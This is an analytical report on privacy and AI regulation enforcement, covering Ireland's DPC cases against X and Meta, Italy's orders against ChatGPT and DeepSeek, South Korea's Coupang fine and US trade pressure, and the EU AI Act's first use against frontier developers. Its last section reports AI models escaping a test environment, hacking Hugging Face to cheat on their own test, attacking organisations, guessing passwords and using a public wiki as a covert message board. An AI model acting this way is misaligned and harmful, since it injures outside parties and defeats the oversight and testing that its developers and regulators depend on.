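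The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law. Small sites like these pose a different problem from Grok. A regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign operator with no assets in its territory, as Griffiths notes of Britain. X has an office in Dublin and revenue across Europe, so the authorities can reach it if they decide to.

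## Ireland's data protection authority and AI training data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which is now examining Grok's images, first acted on the chatbot in 2024, when X was using its European users' public posts to train it. The DPC stopped this within four weeks of going to court, without a fine or a finding of breach. Two months earlier, it had persuaded Meta, through talks alone, to pause a similar plan. The X case drew more attention because it went to court, but both cases ended with the company making a promise and no decision being issued.

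### Why Ireland supervises so many American companies

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, a company's main EU base determines its lead authority. This spares companies 27 parallel inquiries into one product, but it also gives them some choice of regulator, since they decide where to put their European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI (Echo Live, *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*), and also for Apple, LinkedIn and X. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million for the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

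The DPC can't settle these cases alone. It must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if one of them raises a "relevant and reasoned" objection, it has to amend the draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit and whose ruling is binding on the DPC. In 2021 the DPC proposed a fine of at most €50 million for WhatsApp and, after the Board stepped in, imposed €225 million. In 2023 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the Board required one, and the DPC imposed a then-record €1.2 billion. The DPC went to court over the Board's power to order new investigations and lost in January 2025.

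The other authorities get this vote only on a draft decision. If talks end in a promise, there is no draft, so nobody can formally object that the promise is too weak.

Besides pressure from Washington, the DPC faces pressure from Ireland's economic dependence on American companies. They employ roughly 200,000 people in Ireland, and in recent years ten multinationals have paid more than half of the country's corporation tax. The Irish government spent eight years in court trying to avoid collecting €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, and lost in 2024. Companies don't have to threaten the government, because ministers can work out what Ireland would lose if an investment were cancelled.

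Ministers cannot tell the DPC how to decide a case, but the government sets its budget and appoints its commissioners. One of them, Niamh Sweeney, who took office in October 2025, previously worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. Fines go to the Irish treasury, which gives the government a small incentive to favour strict enforcement. The incentive is small because the DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines since 2018, whereas corporation tax brought in about €28 billion in 2024 alone, excluding Apple's back taxes. No public evidence shows that ministers intervened in either training case.

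### X gives up twelve weeks of data

On 8 August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which allows the court to suspend the use of personal data when people's rights need immediate protection. The DPC had never used the power before, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024). Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data* reports that X replied it might be unable to offer its service in Europe if the action succeeded.

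X nevertheless agreed the same day to stop using the data from Europeans' public posts that it had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

Users' data from those twelve weeks was excluded from Grok's future training, but there was no ruling on whether X had needed their consent or on what should happen to any version of Grok that had already been trained on their posts. The privacy campaign group noyb thought this was far too little. It filed complaints in nine EU countries and accused the DPC of being unwilling to enforce the GDPR fully, according to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*.

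The DPC tried to settle the general question by asking the Board for an opinion on AI models. The Board answered in December 2024 that a developer may be able to train on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data, and does not override people's rights. It also said that unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful. But it left national authorities to apply these tests case by case.

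In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. The inquiry covers whether the training was lawful, whether X told its users enough about it, and whether X reused their posts for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The DPC was still collecting information at the end of 2025, and it had apparently not announced a decision by early December 2026, twenty months after the inquiry began.

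In November 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered while working for users. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Even after its 2024 undertaking, X evidently either hadn't asked the DPC about this use beforehand or had started before getting an answer.

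### Meta waits almost a year

Meta planned to train its language model on posts, photos and captions from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and gave Europeans until 26 June 2024 to opt out. It paused the plan on 14 June after talks with the DPC, which had the support of Hamburg's data protection authority, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. Unlike X, Meta stopped before using the data.

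In February 2025 Meta sent the DPC revised plans, and in April it announced that it would go ahead with training on adults' public posts and comments. By then, according to the DPC's annual report, Meta had notified every user, given them more time, and made the objection form simpler and available inside the apps. It had also shown people how to make all their published posts private, which keeps those posts out of the training data, and had improved its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering both the training data and the model's answers.

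On 21 May 2025 the DPC indicated that it would not stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts, and the training began on 27 May. Users had gained almost a year's delay and a much easier way to refuse. Meta still uses the public posts of anyone who doesn't object. The DPC never decided whether letting users object is enough or whether Meta needs their consent, and it never ruled on people who appear in other users' posts but have no account through which to object.

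The DPC insists that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's AI training. At least one specialist publication, Agence Europe, got this wrong in its headline, *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025). Other companies could easily make the same mistake, or conclude that the lack of approval has no practical importance.

The DPC's choice was at least legally defensible, though its timing, during the EU's tariff talks with Washington, invites suspicion. REVERA's *Meta Begins Using EU Users' Public Data for AI Training* notes that on 23 May the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the same training, and German judges had no obvious reason to protect Irish jobs or the trade talks. The DPC had also opened the Grok inquiry and fined TikTok that spring.

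The follow-up by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is harder to defend. The DPC required Meta to report on how well the safeguards were working. In May 2025 it expected the report in October, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI*, but its annual report, published in 2026, said the report was due once Meta had completed a training run with European data. There may be a good technical reason for the difference, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether Meta was late or the DPC had changed the deadline.

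### Italy orders companies to stop

Italy's authority, the Garante, has preferred to issue public orders. It could act against these three services because none of their companies had an EU headquarters at the time, so any national authority could do so.

| Service | Home government | First order | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, a companion chatbot | United States | February 2023: stop using Italians' data | €5m, April 2025 | No court is known to have overturned the fine |
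| ChatGPT | United States | March 2023: stop using Italians' data | €15m, November 2024 | Changes within a month; fine annulled in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | January 2025: stop using Italians' data | None known | App left Italian app stores |

Italy's order against ChatGPT worked about as fast as Ireland's court action. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

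The fine was much less successful. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante finished its case, and the court held that the lead role had passed to Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) stresses that the court did not find OpenAI innocent.

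The ruling gives a company under investigation by a strict authority an awkward incentive to open an office in another country, because doing so may end the case. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to open its Dublin office, so this may not have been its motive. But the Garante had tried to determine whether the original training was lawful, and that question is now open again.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes Europe's record as one fine and "zero survivors". This summary is slightly unfair because it omits Replika, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has achieved little with its fines compared with its emergency orders.

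DeepSeek is a different case because its home state is China. When the Garante asked what data it collected, DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop using Italians' data, a day after the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. China isn't known to have retaliated against Italy, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond over a company with more to lose, since DeepSeek gives its models away and had hardly any European business to protect. Ireland's DPC has also been in contact with DeepSeek, despite the Italian ban, and lists it among the companies whose AI it has supervised.

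### Ireland's large and mostly unpaid fines

Ireland talks to companies, but like Italy it also punishes them. By the end of 2025 the DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines under the GDPR. In 2024 it fined LinkedIn and Meta a total of about €650 million.

In 2025, the first year of Trump's second term, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not fine any American companies. It fined TikTok €530 million for giving staff in China access to European users' data, and the remaining €773,000 in fines that year fell on Irish public bodies. This pattern is consistent with a regulator avoiding conflict with Washington, but it could also be chance, because the DPC finished only one large cross-border inquiry that year, which began long before Trump returned to office.

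In September 2026, two months after Trump threatened tariffs over the DMA fine, the DPC issued its next large fine, of more than €400 million against Google, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The choice of company and the timing count against the suspicion that the DPC was trying to please the White House.

The fine arose from complaints made as far back as 2018, however, and Google may not pay it for years. Irish courts must confirm the DPC's fines before they become payable, and companies can appeal first. Companies have paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines that the DPC has imposed, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A company gains from a breach immediately, and if it earns 5% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine,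 an eight-year wait reduces the fine's real cost by about a third.

Court challenges can also delay orders to change conduct. The DPC told TikTok to bring its data transfers to China into line with the law within six months or suspend them. TikTok argued that it would have to move thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars, and in November 2025 the High Court paused the orders until it could hear the appeal. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). Meta has gone further and challenged a preliminary draft decision, in a case that began with one person's 2018 request for their data.

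### Are undertakings worth having?

X's undertaking compares well with these cases. It took effect at once, and X could hardly appeal against its own promise. But ChatGPT's four-week suspension in Italy shows that a public order can be just as fast. Both authorities got quick results because they could credibly stop a product immediately, and whether they acted publicly or quietly made little difference.

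A better argument for the Irish method is that it gives the regulator early access to products. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process that lets the DPC influence products before launch. Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way, mostly ending in recommendations. OpenAI showed it how ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, works before releasing the product in Europe in July 2025. LinkedIn disclosed its training plans about eight months in advance, then agreed to use less data, drawn from a shorter period, and to filter out sensitive material such as trade union content. Companies would probably show a regulator less if they expected each meeting to end in a fine.

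Five months before LinkedIn came forward, the DPC had fined it €310 million for using members' data for targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. LinkedIn's openness may therefore owe as much to public enforcement as to the DPC's good relations with the industry.

Nobody can yet say how well quiet enforcement avoids provoking Washington. The DPC won its concessions from X and Meta in the summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the risk of retaliation was low anyway. The Grok Bot request is a better test, but it is only weeks old.

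The main weakness is the effect on other companies. If the worst a company can face is a request to stop, the fine F in the model is zero, and the company does best to start using the data and stop when somebody notices, because it keeps whatever it has gained in the meantime. A company that expects a fine for the weeks it used the data has a reason to ask first.

The newest Irish case suggests this is a real problem. On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced that several technology companies had planned to train AI on private messages and emails that their agents could read, and had now committed not to (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). If the DPC's view of the law is right, these companies had prepared a serious breach more than two years after X's undertaking. However, they seem to have dropped the plan without a dispute,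 and a formal inquiry would have taken years to get the same result.

The statement also partly addresses the complaint that undertakings set no precedent. The DPC said plainly that training on private communications breaks the GDPR, so the next company can't claim it didn't know. This is only the regulator's opinion, which a court could reject, but it is clearer than anything the DPC has said about the public posts in the X and Meta cases.

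Checking whether companies keep their commitments remains difficult. X gave its undertaking to the High Court, which can punish a breach as contempt, and anyone can find out which data it covered. The companies in the December statement made theirs to the DPC, which published neither the terms nor the companies' names. Someone who lets an AI agent read their email therefore cannot know whether its maker is one of those companies.

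## Coupang in South Korea: a data breach that became a trade dispute

While Ireland's authority was obtaining promises, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) imposed the largest fine in its history. On 11 June 2026 it fined Coupang, the country's biggest online retailer, 624.7 billion won ($409 million), mainly over a data breach. By then American funds that own Coupang shares had asked the US government for tariffs on South Korea and threatened to take the Korean government to international arbitration.

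More than 90% of Coupang's sales come from Korea (Lee, 2026, *Coupang's Korean dominance*), so it could hardly threaten to leave. Its political leverage came from Washington, because its parent company is American, with headquarters in Seattle and a listing in New York.

The case matters to AI companies because the investors acted in their own names. Section 301 covers unfair treatment of American investment as well as goods and services, so an AI company based outside the United States but partly owned by American funds might put the same pressure on a regulator, though nobody has tested how far the statute extends.

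### A key that nobody replaced

The intruder was a former employee living in China. When the employee left in December 2024, Coupang did not replace a signing key its systems used to verify logins, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*. Anyone with the key could forge a login and open pages of customer data. Digital Today reports that Coupang had left the key in plain text. It had also set the same traffic alarm for pages with personal data as for ordinary product pages, so it missed the surge. The leak lasted from April to November 2025, and Coupang noticed it only after customers complained about a threatening email from the intruder.

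In November 2024, a month before the employee left, the PIPC had fined Coupang 1.6 billion won for earlier leaks affecting more than 20,000 customers and 130,000 delivery workers (Asia Business Daily's *20,000 Customers and 130,000 Delivery Workers' Information Leaked*). The fine was about 1/25,000 of Coupang's annual sales, so it gave the company little reason to spend more on security.

Korean investigators first counted 33.7 million accounts affected by the 2025 breach and later about 37.5 million people, while the investors speak of 3,000 accounts. These figures can both be right because they count different things. In a statement that USTR published as an exhibit, Coupang said the intruder had seen basic details of "numerous customers" but order histories and building entry codes for only about 3,000 accounts. The investors add that the intruder kept data from only about 3,000 accounts.

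### Was the fine harsher than Korean companies receive?

Measured by the number of people exposed, Coupang's breach was about 1.6 times larger than the 2025 cyberattack on SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator. Greenoaks and Altimeter's *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) calculates that the SK Telecom breach was more than 7,000 times larger than Coupang's, but it does so by comparing everyone exposed at SK Telecom with the few accounts whose data the intruder kept at Coupang.

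Comparing the fines also takes some care, because only 423.6 billion won of Coupang's fine was for the breach. The other 201.1 billion won was mainly for collecting records of people's online activity without their consent, according to The Korea Times' *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine* (2026).

| Company | People affected | Fine for the breach | Fine per person | Share of estimated legal maximum |
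|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupang | 37.5 million | 423.6bn won | 11,300 won | about 35% |
| SK Telecom | 23.2 million | 134.8bn won | 5,800 won | at most 45% |
| Duo, a matchmaking service | 427,000 | 1.2bn won | 2,800 won | not known |

Coupang paid about twice as much per person as SK Telecom, but Korean law bases these fines on revenue. The maximum is between 0.9% and 3% of a company's average revenue over three years, excluding unrelated sales, depending on how serious the breach is (Lee (2026), in *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns*). The Korea Times' *Coupang faces possibility of record fine over massive data breach* (2025) estimated the maximum at 1.2 trillion won for Coupang and over 300 billion for SK Telecom. Relative to those limits, the PIPC was no harder on Coupang than on SK Telecom. The Coupang estimate used one year's sales instead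 of a three-year average, so the fine may be somewhat more than 35% of the true maximum, but not by enough to suggest discrimination.

The PIPC's chair, Song Kyung-hee, said the commission had not considered Coupang's nationality and blamed the breach on poor basic security. The commission also accused Coupang of deleting access logs during the investigation and planned to file a criminal complaint about the deletion. SK Telecom is contesting its own fine in court, so a Korean company also thinks the PIPC is too severe.

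The fine was still heavy, nearly equal to Coupang's operating profit for 2025. A business professor quoted by Lee thought it "somewhat excessive". It came to 1.4% of Coupang's annual revenue, according to Reuters' *South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty* (2026). That is about ten times the share of turnover that the European Commission took in its DMA fines.

Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, is a better comparison for the investors' case. According to their petition, Kakao Pay deliberately sent data on more than 40 million users to a Singapore company in the Chinese-owned Alipay group over six years, and paid about $15 million in combined fines. Kakao Pay presumably has much lower revenue than Coupang, which would explain some of the difference in fines. But deliberate conduct is normally a reason for a larger fine, and Coupang's failure was negligence.

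Both sides cite the same competition case. Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the Korean internet company Naver 26.7 billion won in 2020 for adjusting its search results to favour its own services. Min Byoung-dug, a member of parliament for the ruling party, cites this as proof that Korea treats domestic companies equally (Lee (2026), in *'Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination'*). According to the petition, however, Coupang paid about $100 million for similar conduct in 2024 and faced a criminal complaint, while Naver paid $23 million, faced no complaint and later got its fine reversed. The case shows that Korea enforces the rule against its own companies, but not that it does so equally.

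### More than a dozen agencies

The breadth of the Korean response is much harder to defend than the fine. In December 2025 President Lee Jae Myung called for penalties severe enough that companies that harm the public would fear collapse. The prime minister told regulators to approach Coupang "with the same determination used to wipe out mafias". The tax service set up a 150-member audit team, and the Seoul police formed an 86-member task force. Customs, labour and financial regulators opened inquiries, and the land ministry delayed a sale of logistics centres. By late January, officials had conducted about 200 interviews and made over 1,100 requests for documents and other information.

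Most of this had little to do with a stolen signing key. The breach affected about two-thirds of the population, and politicians in most countries would have competed to look tough in response, so Coupang's nationality was not necessarily the reason. But the investors did not strictly need to prove bias against Americans, because Section 301 also covers "unreasonable" practices.

The politicians' statements also made the PIPC's job harder. Song promised in January that the investigation would ignore nationality, but the president has publicly called for ruinous penalties, so any large fine looks as if he ordered it.

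### What became of the investors' two claims

Greenoaks and Altimeter, whose combined stakes in Coupang were worth more than $1.5 billion, filed their petition on 22 January 2026, almost five months before the fine. They asked for tariffs on Korean goods, restrictions on Korean services, and a more detailed Korean promise not to discriminate. Greenoaks' founder, Neil Mehta, sits on Coupang's board but says he acted independently of the company, according to Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026).

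The funds withdrew the petition on 9 March, just as the USTR's 45 days for a decision ran out, after what they called constructive discussions with the agency. According to Financial News' *U.S. investors withdraw Coupang 'Section 301' petition, but dispute with Korea continues* (2026), they said a petition about one company could duplicate the broader investigations Washington was planning. The withdrawal also meant the USTR did not have to rule publicly on the complaint.

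The second claim does not depend on the USTR. The trade agreement between the two countries lets American investors seek compensation from the Korean government before an international tribunal. Greenoaks and Altimeter gave notice of a claim in January, which started a 90-day period for talks, and three more American funds joined them on 11 February (Business Wire, *Abrams Capital, Durable Capital Partners and Foxhaven Join Greenoaks and Altimeter*, 2026). Greenoaks (2026) said in March that this action "continues independently". The 90 days ended in April, but the funds have apparently not announced a formal claim.

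Arbitration adds to the regulator's possible loss (L in the model) without any decision by the home government. A finance ministry may have to pay for what a privacy regulator did, and neither can end the case by satisfying Washington. But the investors would have to show how much of their loss the government caused. By late September, Coupang's shares had fallen 50.7% from their level before it disclosed the breach. The breach itself must have caused some of that fall, because it damaged customers' trust and cost the company a large sum in compensation vouchers.

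### Support from Congress

The political campaign continued after the petition was withdrawn. In April, 54 House Republicans urged Seoul to stop what they called discriminatory regulation, and the Korean embassy rejected the charge (The Korea Herald's *Gov't retorts unfair treatment against Coupang in reply to US lawmakers' letter*). On 1 July, three weeks after the fine, the House Judiciary Committee accused Korea in a 35-page report of "discriminatory attacks" on Coupang and other American companies. Korea's foreign ministry answered that the report reflected "only Coupang's unilateral claims", as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*. A White House official nevertheless told the Korean news agency Yonhap that Korea had "singled out" the company.

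The Republican senator Bernie Moreno took a more careful position. In a letter posted in August by Senator Moreno's office (2026), he conceded that the breach "deserves investigation and may warrant even-handed enforcement", but asked the USTR to investigate a wider pattern of unfair treatment. The USTR does not appear to have opened such an investigation.

Min attributes this support to lobbying. He says Coupang spent $10.75 million on lobbying in the five years after its 2021 stock market listing and went from four lobbyists to 32. He adds that Jamieson Greer, now the Trade Representative, received a $10,000 advisory fee from Coupang in 2024, when he was a partner in a law firm. The fee is poor evidence of influence because it is small and Greer's office did not open the investigation that Coupang's investors wanted. The lobbying budget better explains why Congress took up this company's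 case, though American complaints about Korean regulation are much older.

### Which American pressure was about Coupang?

South Korea had a lot to lose. Its 2025 trade deal with Washington set a 15% tariff on most Korean goods in return for a pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Seoul wanted American support for nuclear-powered submarines. In November 2025 it promised "to ensure that U.S. companies are not discriminated against" in digital rules. South Korea can still fine American companies under this promise, so whether it broke the promise depends largely on how its treatment of Coupang compares with its treatment of SK Telecom and Kakao Pay.

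| American action in 2026 | Stated reason | Link to Coupang |
|---|---|---|
| January: Trump threatens to raise the tariff on Korean goods to 25% | Korea's parliament had not approved the trade deal | None stated |
| March: Section 301 case on excess capacity | Too much manufacturing capacity | Korea's trade negotiator denied any |
| By June: Secretary of State Marco Rubio says a tariff agreement has suffered | Korea's treatment of American companies | Probable, and widely assumed in Korea |
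| July: State Department expresses "significant concerns" | A Korean law on false information online | None; the dispute concerns another law |
| October: visas delayed or refused for two Korean politicians | None made public | Suspected |
| November: tariffs proposed, with a 15% cap for Korea | Excess capacity | None; Japan gets the same cap |

Korea's negotiator made his denial the day after the March case opened (Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe* (2026)). He had an obvious interest in keeping the two subjects apart, but the November proposal supports his denial. If Washington had wanted to use that case to punish Korea for the fine, it could have proposed a higher rate for Korea than for Japan.

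Rubio's remark is therefore the clearest official statement linking tariffs to the treatment of American companies. It suggests that the dispute caused delay and uncertainty for Korea. In September, *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* (Lee, 2026) still described the regulators' hard line as complicating negotiations over the investment pledge. The visa problems may have been another consequence. Citing Coupang, a member of Congress has also proposed a bill to bar foreign officials accused of discriminating against American companies, but it has not become law.

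### Could Korea have settled quietly?

A person close to Coupang's negotiations said the company had asked for a "constructive off-ramp" hundreds of times in seven months, including a fair technical review and an appropriate penalty (Shim (2026), in *How a dispute over e-commerce firm Coupang is testing US-South Korea ties*). Kim Dong-suk, a Korean American activist, urged Seoul in August to resolve the dispute quietly (Park (2026), in *Korean American activist warns Seoul against escalating Coupang row*).

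A quiet settlement would probably have come too late to prevent the dispute, because the investors filed their petition and House Republicans wrote their letter before the PIPC had fined anyone. Ireland's talks stopped Meta before it used people's data, but the intruder had already seen Coupang's data by the time the PIPC began its investigation. The main remaining purpose of enforcement was to make other companies replace their keys, and a quiet settlement would have given them little reason to do so.

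Korean authorities have continued to pursue Coupang since the fine. In September the Seoul High Court refused to suspend a Fair Trade Commission inspection of the company. Coupang had not cooperated with the inspection, arguing that it had received no advance notice. In October Coupang filed two lawsuits against the data protection fines, according to The News International's *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach* (2026). If the court greatly reduced the fines, its ruling would support the investors' complaint but weaken their claim that an American company cannot get a fair hearing in Korea.

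### The platform bill

American pressure seems to have had more effect on bills in Korea's parliament that would impose special duties on dominant online platforms. In July 2025, 43 members of Congress complained to the administration about Korean legislative plans that they said would put successful American companies at a disadvantage. That November, according to the investors' petition, Washington warned Seoul that discriminatory digital regulation could lead to a Section 301 investigation. The bills have stalled without a US tariff, although Korean platforms such as Naver had their own reasons to dislike them. According to Drezner's research, a count of imposed sanctions misses this kind of success.

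The same parliament did raise the maximum fine for large data breaches from 3% of sales to 10%, with effect from September 2026. The higher limit does not apply to earlier breaches, including Coupang's. Based on its 2024 sales, Coupang could be fined up to about 4 trillion won for a similar breach under the new limit, more than six times the amount it is contesting in court.

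## The first enforcement of the AI Act against frontier developers

The AI Act's rules for the most powerful models are meant to prevent harm, whereas South Korea's regulators acted after an intruder had seen millions of people's data. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. By 6 December the Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not opened a formal investigation or fined anyone.

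### What developers have to do

Article 53 of the Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The company must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models against theft. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils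 global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026).

Companies have until August 2027 to comply with these duties for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission can therefore enforce the duties first against the newest models, which are also the most capable.

### The code of practice

Article 55 is short and general, so the Act provides for a code of practice that spells out what developers should do. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must still comply and has to show it some other way.

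The safety chapter is the most demanding. Signatories write down how they will handle systemic risks, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

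The code's drafters had faced pressure from both sides. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. In April, according to press reports, the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code in a letter to the Commission. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) and other negotiators of the Act asked Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to reject any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks.

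The US government did not stop the code, and most of the leading American developers signed it within weeks. It is harder to say whether pressure from the government weakened the text, because the companies were lobbying for many of the same changes.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers over these developers are in four articles, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out.

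| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have experts do it, and demand access to it | To check compliance, it must first find the information from Article 91 insufficient |
| 93 | Order the developer to comply or reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It normally holds a structured dialogue first |
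| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer |

A case can skip steps. The Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*) or for giving a misleading answer. During the structured dialogue, a developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. These would resemble the undertakings Ireland obtained from X, except that a formal decision would back them.

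The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For larger developers, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is the lowest maximum in the four EU laws and too low to deter a very profitable breach. Article 101 also has no equivalent of the daily penalties that gave the Commission its strongest threat against Apple and Meta.

Restricting sales would hurt a large developer more than a fine. If a company earns a fifth of its worldwide revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals about 55 days of its EU revenue, so a withdrawal lasting more than eight weeks would cost it more in sales than the fine.

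### Three months of questions

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen described two sets of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The first set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, mainly because they had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. In the second, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they kept people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

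Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. At that stage, therefore, the AI Office was using its formal powers mostly on companies that had been slow to talk, and was dealing quietly with the rest.

Events made that harder to sustain. In the July incident, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of its kind. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz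 as a message board. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before mentioned the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

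By 9 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. It sent them because the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This was an escalation because the companies, which had been in regular contact with the Commission, now risked a fine if their answers were misleading.

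In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from an article in Rapporteur.

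On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. But a spokesperson said in a statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Thirty-six evaluators

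Stan puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Two months later, the New York Times counted about 40 in the office's AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Twelve developers have probably trained a model above the threshold for systemic risk, so the office has about three evaluators for each. By comparison, South Korea's tax service assigned 150 people to audit one company, Coupang.

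The Commission can add to these numbers by appointing outside experts. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

The AI Office depends on the companies for most of what it knows, so more staff would solve only part of the problem. Officials investigating X could try its advertising archive and see that it didn't work. But a model in testing runs on its developer's own computers, and outsiders may hear of an accident only if the developer or a victim reports it. Article 92 entitles the Commission to demand access, but officials have to know which model and which test to ask about.

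According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the Graz wiki incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the report was late, or whether the five-day rule applied at all, since posting messages on somebody's wiki may not count as a serious breach.

Credibility in the earlier cases depended mostly on whether the regulator would act on what it knew. Here it also depends on whether the AI Office can detect breaches. If developers think it will find only half as many, p falls by half, even without any threat from Washington. A developer may not care whether it expects to escape punishment because of a tariff threat or a shortage of engineers, but the two problems need different solutions.

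### Does the Act cover an accident in testing?

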